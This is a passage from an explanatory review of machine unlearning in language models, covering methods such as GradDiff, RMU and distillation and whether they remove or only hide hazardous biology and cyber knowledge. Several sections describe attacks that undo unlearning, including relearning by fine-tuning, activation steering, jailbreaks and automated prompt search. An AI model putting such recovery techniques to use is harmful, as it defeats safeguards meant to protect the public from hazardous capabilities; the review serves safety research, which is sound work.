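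Better data also reduced the damage for most methods. GradDiff's average accuracy on all retain questions was 24% after training on the older set and 45% after training on SUITE, compared with 51% for the original model. The share of facts it revealed fell from 16% to 4%. JensUn, PDU and JensUn++ also had higher retain accuracy and revealed fewer facts. For these four methods, a more accurate boundary improved both retention and removal, much as Mohs surgery lets a surgeon spare more skin while missing less tumour. NPO revealed far fewer facts but had slightly lower retain accuracy, and RMU still revealed every fact.

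### A precise method and its limits

Peleg and colleagues also developed JensUn++, which had the best overall balance in their tests. It trains the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities on retain questions and to say that it cannot verify the information on forget questions. Some training examples begin with part of the true answer and then switch to the refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to answer. Without these partial answers in training, the model still revealed 48% of the Challenger facts, although its training loss was almost zero.

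When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics from the same Llama model one after another, the share of facts it revealed fell from 95% to 3%, while average accuracy on retain questions fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. Accuracy on the nearest tier dropped more, from 44% to 38.7%, so even the most precise method they tested removed some adjacent knowledge. Requests in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks drew out no further facts.

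These conditions favour precise removal. The four topics are well-documented episodes, each with a list of 25 facts, and the largest of the three models has nine billion parameters. Peleg and colleagues also chose the methods' settings on the Challenger topic, so the results for that topic may somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Nobody has a comparable list for weapons expertise, which includes skill and judgement as well as facts. Sondej and Yang expect that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than they did, and they note that the existing collections of hazardous text are mostly benign. A selective method that followed such a collection closely could therefore still remove the wrong things.

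SUITE also counts a refusal as forgetting. JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, so a score of zero may reflect suppression rather than removal. After further training, the model that had revealed none of the Challenger facts revealed 16% of them.

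## The case that unlearning after training only hides a capability

Wide and narrow margins both assume that the target has a location, so that a developer who knew enough could cut around it. Sceptics think this isn't true of a finished model, because training spreads each document's influence over many weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. On this view, the knowledge is like tumour cells that have spread to a breast cancer patient's bone marrow, where neither a wider nor a more precise cut would reach them.

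The comparison fits a broad skill better than a single fact, because a skill that rests on thousands of facts and habits would have no single edge to cut along. Researchers can sometimes trace a single fact to particular layers of a model, but even then the layers vary, and *TULIP* (2026) selects which ones to work on separately for each input.

Critics of unlearning often run three claims together:

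- Current methods hide knowledge and leave it in the weights.
- Any method applied after training can only hide knowledge.
- Hiding knowledge is not good enough.

The case that unlearning after training only hides a capability includes several claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven. A developer could agree that current methods hide knowledge and still expect better methods to remove it, or think that hiding it is enough for a model whose weights stay private.

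### What gradient ascent and RMU change

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. Instead of making the training text more probable, it makes the forget set F less probable, by lowering the loss

L_GA(θ) = average over x in F of log p_θ(x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a text in the forget set, and p_θ(x) for the probability that a model with those weights gives to x. The loss has no floor, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Without a counterweight, training eventually wrecks the whole model, an outcome that Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, call catastrophic collapse. GradDiff, one of the methods in Peleg's tests, therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set R:

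L_GradDiff(θ) = L_GA(θ) − λ · average over x in R of log p_θ(x)

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. NPO, also in those tests, is a more stable variant of gradient ascent.

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on activations, the numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next as it processes a text. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

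L_RMU(θ) = average over x in F of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over x in R of ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²

- h_θ(x) is the activation at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of x.
- h_0(x) is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model.
- u is a random direction of length 1, fixed before unlearning starts.
- c sets how far along u the activation should go.
- α is the weight of the retain term, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance.

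The first term pushes the activations on target text towards one arbitrary point, while the second keeps the activations on other text where they were. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for any hazardous question. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically why this should make the model less confident about its next token, so that it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

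The two approaches are closer than they look. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, analyse what happens to the loss ℓ on a target answer when a small random push v shifts the activation z:

average of ℓ(z + v) ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2) · Tr(H)

where μ is the variance of the push in each direction and Tr(H) is the total curvature of the loss around z. If the loss curves upwards, the added term is positive, so scrambling the activations makes the target answer less probable, much as NPO does directly. The derivation assumes a small push, which RMU's need not be. Dang, Hoang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of method "hide rather than erase target knowledge", with words from the forget set acting as triggers that make the model fail. That would fit RMU's reaction to the capitalised word "Challenger" in Peleg's tests.

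### How knowledge survives successful unlearning

Gradient ascent succeeds once the target text has become improbable, and RMU succeeds once one layer's activations have moved. Training can meet either objective by disrupting how the model retrieves the knowledge while leaving it in the weights, because neither loss measures what the weights store.

Part of each layer, called the MLP, works rather like a look-up table. It contains many value vectors, each of which pushes the output towards certain words, and for each input it computes a coefficient that scales each vector. Suppose one value vector adds 6 to the score of the right answer when its coefficient is 1, and the only alternative is a wrong answer with a score of 0. The model then gives the right answer a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + 1), or 99.8%. If unlearning changes the coefficient to −1, the probability falls to 0.2%. Unlearning would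 then look successful on both the loss and any question-and-answer test, although the value vector has not changed.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found much the same thing in two real models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They made each model unlearn ten well-known concepts, using GradDiff or a method that trains the model to prefer other answers. Then they restored parts of the original model and scored how much of the original output returned, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Restoring only the value vectors scored below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients together with the attention states, which carry information between words, scored above 0.9.

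The high scores are more informative than the low ones because the original coefficients could hardly have reproduced the original answers unless the unlearned model's value vectors still held the knowledge. But those coefficients also carry information about which vectors to use, so someone with only the unlearned model would find the knowledge harder to recover.

RMU's design partly explains why knowledge survives it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version of the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They changed the weights in only three layers, so whatever the other layers stored is still there. They nevertheless thought at first that the method did more than hide knowledge, because linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read an answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than guessing. But RMU works by scrambling activations, so the probes could have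 failed even if the knowledge remained. According to a later account of RMU, reproduced in *Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering*, the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Evidence from activations

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation for why such changes are easy to undo. The researchers recorded the MLP activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent had mainly changed the dominant components. Further training on target material then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while changes to the minor components were much more likely to last.

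For component k, the researchers derive

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and a is a positive constant. If a dominant component has recovered by 95%, a component with a hundredth of its variance will have recovered by only about 3%. The derivation treats training as approximately linear, and assumes that the attacker's texts share their dominant components with the forget set. That second assumption is plausible, because dominant components reflect what many texts have in common. On this account, as on Sondej and Yang's, related text repairs the general patterns that unlearning disturbed, and the details of individual facts had hardly changed in the first place.

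In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared activations before unlearning, after it, and after brief retraining, mainly in Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One of their measures, mean PCA distance, is how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's two largest principal components, averaged over layers. They applied 100 unlearning requests to Yi-6B one after another, using gradient ascent at three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), and then fine-tuned it once on the forget set.

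| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after retraining | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set. After unlearning at either of the two higher rates, it seemed from its answers to have forgotten nearly everything. But at 0.000005, its activations had moved relatively little and its accuracy recovered fully. At 0.00003, they had moved more than ten times as far and the accuracy was permanently lost.

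Forget accuracy alone is ambiguous, because fine-tuning could have taught the model the material again. Retain accuracy is better evidence, because fine-tuning on the forget set was not meant to teach the retained material. At the middle rate, retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, then returned to 65.0% after this fine-tuning. Most of the retained knowledge must therefore have survived while the model was failing nearly every test of it. Only the highest rate made forgetting permanent, but it also ruined the model, with retain accuracy staying below 2%.

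Xu and colleagues cite centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of activations in two models. After a single unlearning request, it was close to its maximum of 1, meaning the activations had barely changed. A model could lose a few facts without much change to this arrangement, so a high CKA does not show that those facts are still there. CKA also came last, with 0.05 out of 1, when Lee, Kim and Jo compared 20 measures of unlearning on 150 unlearned versions of a small Llama model. They scored each measure on how well it separated models that had seen the target data from models that had not, and on how stable it was when they compressed or briefly retrained a model.

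The best of the 20, with 0.95, was their own Unlearning Depth Score. To compute it, they run the original model on a target fact, replace its activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model, and record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. If it hardly falls, the transplanted activations still carry the fact. They repeat this with activations from a retrained reference. Let e_l be the fall at layer l with the unlearned model and d_l the fall with the retrained one. Then

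score = Σ d_l · (e_l / d_l) / Σ d_l

with each ratio e_l / d_l held between 0 and 1, and the sums covering only layers where d_l is above a small threshold. If d_l is 2 and 1 in two layers, and e_l is 0.5 and 1, the score is (0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.5: unlearning has removed a quarter of the fact's trace from one layer and all of it from the other.

As a check, a one-billion-parameter model trained without half of the forget set scored 0.496. Hiding and removal therefore look like two ends of a scale. But the score requires a retrained reference model, which frontier developers will seldom have.

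### Edits that last longer

This is good evidence that the common methods mainly hide what they target. It is much weaker evidence that every later method must do the same, and some edits have already done better.

Xu and colleagues never saw lasting, targeted forgetting in their main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closer with WAGLE, which limits gradient ascent to the most influential weights. Forget accuracy in Yi-6B fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But retain accuracy also fell by 14 points, and this test did not include retraining on the forget set, the quickest way to bring knowledge back.

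The study of principal components produced a stronger counterexample. Its method, Minor Component Unlearning, subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the loss, so training has to act on the minor ones. Adding it to RMU alone helped very little. The researchers then combined it with Sondej and Yang's CIR and with a loss that turns each MLP's output away from its original direction. This combination lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.0% to 22.8%, and training on related hazardous material raised it only to 26.4%, about the level of guessing. After plain RMU, the same training raised the score from 26.7% to 49.8%. The combined method lowered the model's MMLU score by less than one point.

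The choice of components seems to matter. When the researchers subtracted the same number of random directions instead, the score after retraining on cyberattack material was 37.6%, compared with 31.6% for their method. They did not test jailbreaks or compression, so some of the knowledge may survive in a form that retraining did not recover. Still, if edits to a finished model can only hide knowledge, it is unclear why so little of it returned.

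### Distilling the unlearned model

A developer can discard the old weights instead of looking for a better way to edit them. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an experiment that shows why this might help. They trained some small models on English and Korean, with Korean as the target for unlearning, and others on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the target. In each setting, they also trained a clean model on data that excluded the target.

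They then fine-tuned the original model until its outputs matched those of the clean model almost perfectly, on both target and other material. No method that trains only on outputs could achieve a better result. Yet when they retrained the matched and clean models on the target material, the matched model learned it much faster. A model with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned the target material at about the clean model's speed. The two matched models behaved alike and differed mainly in their starting weights, so the leftover capability must have been in the original model's weights.

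A developer has no clean model to imitate, so Lee, Foote and colleagues use an unlearned one as the teacher:

1. Unlearn the target with an existing method, such as GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on target text as uniform as possible.
2. Create a student of the same design with random weights.
3. Run unlabelled training text through both, and adjust the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's.

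The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that the teacher has but never outputs should have little chance of reaching it. The method therefore depends on how well the teacher hides the target capability. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of target problems right and only 62% of the others, while the MaxEnt teacher got 1.3% and 80%. Distillation from the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well than distillation from the MaxEnt teacher, but better than RMU alone.

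Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise of the kind used to start training, β scales the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the extent of the damage (it is unrelated to the α in RMU's loss). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. With both set to 1, nothing of the old model remains. UNDO is closer to chemotherapy than to surgery, because it damages the whole network and relies on the useful parts to recover. A higher dose made relearning harder and took longer to repair.

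At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Saving on labels may matter more than saving on computation, since 60% of the cost of training a frontier model is still enormous. But many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and unlearning the teacher first would add little to their costs.

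The results on hazardous knowledge were less impressive. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied their method at a mild setting (α = 0.25) to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model became more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little repair, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. Nobody has yet shown that a fuller repair would close the gap.

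A sceptic could reply that a student with fresh weights is a new model, not an unlearned version of the old one. This reply preserves the claim that methods applied after training can only hide a capability, but it limits the claim to methods that keep the old weights. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who wants a model without the capability.

### When hiding is enough

How much surviving knowledge matters depends on who can reach it. Li and colleagues designed their method for closed models, which people use through a provider's interface without access to the weights. After unlearning, a seven-billion-parameter model's score on hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also tested, on only two questions, an automated attack that searches for wording that defeats a model's safeguards. The attack broke the original version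 of a larger model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Dang, Pham and colleagues suggest that one reason is that RMU's scrambling also deprives such an attack of the signal it needs to improve its wording.

Hiding a capability can fail even when the model is closed, as Peleg's indirect questions showed, but the provider can add filters, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which in April 2025 reverted an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Some doctors similarly use continued treatment and regular checks to manage a cancer they cannot eradicate.

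When a model's weights are public, users can switch off its filters, fine-tune it and share copies that the developer can't recall. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make that fine-tuning burdensome. Even real removal only delays an attacker, who can teach the model the material again, but merely hiding the knowledge may delay them very little. The same applies to a closed model if someone steals its weights.

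Some closed providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. *Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering* acknowledges that fine-tuning can restore what RMU hid, but notes that a provider can apply unlearning after the customer's training, just before deploying the model. Li and colleagues propose keeping the original model as well and offering it only to approved professionals who need the hazardous knowledge, such as virologists and security researchers.

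## What a relearning test can show

A relearning test can bring back forgotten answers even if unlearning had removed them from the weights. The model may have learned the answers from the new training text, or worked them out from knowledge it was supposed to keep. A tester has to rule out both possibilities before treating the answers as residue left in the weights.

### Related text that leaves out the answers

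The obvious precaution is to keep the test answers out of the retraining text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made this a rule. They point out that an earlier test retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions those books answer, such as who Harry's friends are.

In one experiment, researchers made two language models unlearn texts on biological and cyber attacks. They then chose 15 test questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had GPT write paragraphs of general knowledge, making sure that no paragraph answered a test question. The models answered 70 questions in their own words before and after training on those paragraphs, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. For unlearning by gradient ascent, the average score rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

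These scores may exaggerate how much hazardous knowledge came back. GPT-4 gave higher scores to more relevant answers, and a model that has just trained on articles about influenza will probably write more relevant text about influenza whether or not it has regained any hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had also made some answers nearly gibberish, so part of the gain may come from the model writing normal sentences again.

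The result of a simpler experiment with first names is harder to explain in other ways. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on lists of common names in which "Mark" sometimes followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The table gives the share of test prompts for which the pair returned.

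| Steps of further training | Pair appeared 7 times in the original lists | 5 times | 3 times | Once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 | 48% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| 17 | 100% | 97% | 23% | 0% |

If the shortened lists had taught the model to write "Mark", it should have done so in the last column too. The difference between the columns must come from the original training, so the link between the names had survived unlearning. Even gibberish, which contains no information about names, brought the pair back in 9% of cases.

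### Why the facts must be independent

Facts in the training text can help the model guess the facts in the test, even if the text leaves out the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) therefore looked for facts that can't be guessed from one another. For example, knowing the year of one battle is little help in guessing the year of another.

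They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that has truly lost this fact should have the same weights, apart from chance differences between training runs. In symbols,

I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells nothing about the other. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

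1. Collect independent facts that the model knows, and unlearn all of them.
2. Train the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts, called T.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth, called V.

Training on T may undo a general tendency to give wrong answers to this kind of question, but it gives the model no information about V. If the model now answers the questions in V correctly, the answers must have come from its weights. Because the facts in T and V are independent, a tester can also retrain the model much more heavily than if they overlapped. Deeb and Roger trained on 628 facts, whereas a tester using overlapping facts has to stop early or risk teaching the model the answers.

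They applied the test to Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The facts came from its original training and included dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from a version of WMDP with the overlaps taken out. They tried RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers, and set each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its retain accuracy. They then calculated

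recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. When RMU was used to unlearn the dates, retraining recovered most of the facts even when unlearning had been strong enough to lower retain accuracy to 25%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge has returned because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, so a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of about 62%. Guessing alone gives 25%. The unlearned model has then regained about 37 of the 45 points that the original scored above guessing, or about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

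### Two checks on the method

Deeb and Roger also made up names and paired them with random birth years, which guarantees that the facts are independent. They took a model that had never seen any of these birth years and trained it on T. It scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above guessing, so training on T had taught it almost nothing about V.

They also checked whether the test detects residue they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the first half still contained everything the model had learned about them. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Training on T quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

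Deeb and Roger got a different result when they taught the model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them without restricting the layers. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. If the original model scored 90%, a rate of 35% would mean a score of about 31%, roughly what the model that had never seen the birthdays achieved. Either these two methods had removed the birthdays, or the birthdays were still in the model in a form the test could not recover.

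Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, invented facts, which a model learns through fine-tuning, are a poor guide to how well a method removes facts from the model's original training. But invented facts are the easiest to test properly, because the tester can always find a model that never learned them. Nobody has retrained Llama 3 without the dates of twentieth-century events, so the evidence for those dates depends on the argument that one date does not reveal another. That argument is convincing for exact years but less so for exam questions, where general knowledge can often eliminate a wrong option.

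### When the test supplies the answers

A relearning test can introduce the knowledge it is meant to detect, just as a contaminated dish can grow bacteria that were not in the wound swab. A pathologist examining a slide can overlook tumour cells but does not add them by looking.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of contamination in TOFU, a popular benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have learned TOFU's contents because it was released before the benchmark existed. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly.

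Facts about one invented author should not help the model answer questions about another, so the questions must share patterns that help it choose. Perhaps the correct options tend to sound different from the wrong ones. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for residual knowledge.

This objection is strongest when a lot of training produces a modest improvement. It is much less plausible for a result by Łucki and colleagues that Feng and colleagues themselves cite. After RMU, a model scored 29.9% on hazardous biology questions. Training on only five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples cannot teach that much biology. They might restore the model's ability to choose an answer letter, but choosing the right letter would still require knowledge of biology.

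Feng and colleagues' second objection concerns what the score measures. A tester can compare the probabilities the model gives either to the letters A to D or to the full text of each answer. Retrained models tended to return to their original accuracy on hazardous biology when scored by letter, but not when scored by text, particularly after NPO. A model that can again pick the right letter may therefore be much less useful to someone who wants it to explain something.

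A small forum study from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Its author raised the hazardous biology scores of two RMU-type models by altering their activations, and read the explanations they gave for the recovered answers. Only 40–47% of the explanations supported the correct answer, and the rest were irrelevant, contradictory or incoherent. But even for questions the models had answered correctly throughout, only 60–63% of the explanations were sound. The unlearned models were evidently poor at explaining their answers in general, so the 40–47% figure does not mean that more than half of the recovered knowledge was spurious.

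The same study retrained six unlearned models on school mathematics. The model unlearned with GradDiff improved from 26% to 54% on hazardous biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 25% to 55%. Mathematics problems contain no virology, so the biology must have been in the weights. It is less clear how much of it was hazardous, because a model that regains general biology and exam-taking ability will also do better on WMDP. The RMU model's biology score rose from 28% to 70% while its MMLU score fell slightly, which is much better evidence that specific knowledge had survived.

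### Sentences of the same form

Hu and colleagues found that related text generally revived more of the unlearned material than unrelated text did, which suggests that subject matter drives recovery. A later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm this. It sorted relearning texts into three levels of relevance, and the most relevant texts revived the most material.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in the comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. BLUR also measured recovery at a single point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and used its best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text produced about as much recovery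 as descriptions of the characters.

They then used TOFU to compare the effects of subject matter and sentence form. They made a model unlearn ten of the invented authors and checked whether it could still give each author's full name when given the author's place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born, and the other contained full-name questions about different people.

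To measure how alike two sentences are in form, Yoon and colleagues count the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer sentence)

"Born in Rome" and "born in Lima" are both 12 characters long and, ignoring case, differ by three changes, so their similarity is 0.75. The full-name questions about other people had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the forgotten authors.

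The form of the retraining questions mattered more than their subject. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the forgotten authors revived none of their names, even after many steps. This happened even though that set contained the names, in sentences saying where each person was born. Retraining on full-name questions about other people revived the forgotten names after only a few steps, although none of those names appeared in the set.

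Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to gradient ascent, which had suppressed the opening phrase of each answer more strongly than the name that followed. That phrase was much the same in every answer ("The full name of the author born in…"), so retraining on similar sentences restored it, and the name came back with it. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, retraining after 50 unlearning steps no longer restored the names.

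These results suggest that the names had stayed in the weights, because the model could hardly have guessed an exact full name from questions about other people. They also make negative results harder to trust, because someone who retrained the model only on text about the forgotten authors would have found nothing and might have concluded that the names were gone. The paraphrased version may have a similar weakness, since a different kind of relearning text might still bring the names back.

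### Giving a retrained model the same test

Comparison with the retrained reference can separate old knowledge from new learning if both models are given exactly the same additional training. If the text or the questions supply the answers, the reference should improve too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends using such a reference to judge unlearning in general, rather than relying on outputs alone.

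| Unlearned model after retraining | Reference after the same training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers return | Answers do not appear | The weights still held the knowledge |
| Answers return | Answers appear just as fast | The training text or retained knowledge supplied them |
| Answers do not return | Answers do not appear | The knowledge is gone, or this test cannot reach it |
| Answers do not return | Answers appear | Unlearning damaged the model or made it harder to train |

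Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ran this comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. With each unlearning method, they tried to make a model forget 500 aeroplane pictures, a tenth of that class, chosen because they were unusual and hard to recognise. A model retrained without these pictures classified slightly under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on them to about the same level and so appeared to have worked.

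Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the models further on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. For several of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed the same. Since all the models received the same extra training, the difference must come from what the unlearned models had kept from the forgotten pictures.

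The contrast appeared only with unusual pictures. A model that has never seen a particular ordinary photograph of an aeroplane will still recognise the aeroplane, so there is nothing to recover and the test has no power. For the same reason, Deeb and Roger had to choose facts that a model could not guess.

Chen and colleagues tested several methods on language models using TOFU and included a retrained reference. The table shows extraction strength for a Llama model with one billion parameters. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as a model reproduces more of the forgotten answers.

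| Model | Before further training | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forgotten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

The last column is the most informative because that training included forgotten material and could have taught it directly. The training raised the reference by only 0.007 but the RMU model by 0.637. The patterns that Feng and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions about TOFU therefore cannot explain this result. Even the most resistant version of Chen and colleagues' method ended somewhat above the reference, and its resistance came with a large loss of general ability.

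In other cases the control clears a method that would otherwise look bad. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested classifiers that had unlearned a whole category of pictures. They adjusted only the final layer, using artificial data points in place of pictures, and scored how well the category returned without harming the others. Then they subtracted the score of a retrained reference:

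excess recovery = score of the unlearned model − score of the retrained reference

The subtraction matters because a classifier that has never seen a tiger has still learned about stripes and fur from other animals, and may need only a small adjustment to recognize tigers. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some exceeded the reference. For the rest, recovery is not evidence of residue, since a model that had never seen the category could learn it just as well.

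The control matters most for frontier models, but it is also hardest to obtain for them, and substitutes differ from the tested model in other ways. Feng and colleagues used a model older than the benchmark. This works for invented authors but not for hazardous biology, which has been in textbooks and papers for decades. The closest substitute for biology is a model whose developer filtered out the subject before training, although the amount of training this model needs to recover the knowledge depends on how much the filter removed.

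### Residue that leaves no sign

Relearning tests can also miss knowledge that is still there. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a model that has a single weight, θ, and always outputs its value. For a target y, the loss is ½(θ − y)², and one training step at learning rate η changes the weight to

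new θ = (1 − η) · θ + η · y

Let the weight start at 0 and the learning rate be 0.1. The model first sees one harmful example, whose label Y is either +1 or −1, and the weight becomes 0.1 × Y. It then sees 50 safe examples with label 0, each of which multiplies the weight by 0.9. What remains is

θ = 0.1 × 0.9^50 × Y ≈ 0.0005 × Y

The output is almost zero, as if the model had never been trained on the harmful example. But the weight has the same sign as the label, which was +1 or −1, so anyone who looks at the weight can read the label with certainty, and nothing has been removed by Deeb and Roger's definition.

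Suppose a tester retrains the model on the harmful example, again at a rate of 0.1, until the loss falls to 0.01. Each step multiplies the loss by 0.81. The exposed model starts from a loss of 0.4995, and a model that never saw the example starts from 0.5. After 18 steps both are at about 0.0113, and after 19 both are at about 0.0091. Both models need 19 steps, so the test cannot distinguish them.

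Even without the safe examples, the exposed model would need 18 steps, an advantage of only one step, so they are not the main reason for its slow recovery. Six safe examples are enough to remove that advantage. A large model differs in many ways, and rounding or later training could destroy such a faint trace. Someone who can only fine-tune the model would also gain nothing from the trace. The example shows why removal should not be inferred from slow recovery, but it is not evidence that real models leak secrets through the signs of their weights.

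Fast recovery can also mislead. In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, a model multiplies its input by a weight that starts at 0, and the task is to output the input unchanged. The model contains no information about the task, yet one training step of size 1 sets the weight to 1 and solves it. The control would work here, because a reference in the same state would recover equally fast. More generally, two models with the same behaviour and information can recover at different speeds if their weights are represented differently.

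Unlearning can also make it harder for a model to learn. Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from a very small language model, which then needed about 252 steps to regain it, compared with about 75 for a version that had never learned the skill. An unlearned model cannot contain less of a skill than a model that never had it, so a longer recovery time is a sign of some other change. That change may be useful against an attacker, but it is not extra proof of removal.

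At worst, unlearning damages a model so badly that it has little ability left to recover. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous material. The RMU version, in which unlearning had changed the target more than the rest of the model, regained 27 percentage points on biology and cyber questions. Some versions that regained little had already collapsed in general use. Anyone who reports a small recovery should therefore include how well the model performs on other tasks.

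Comparing methods by the size of the rebound creates a similar problem. A model that climbs from 30% to 50% rebounds more than one that climbs from 45% to 50%, though both end with the same score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* deals with this by comparing the final scores on held-out facts of methods that had nearly equal accuracy before retraining.

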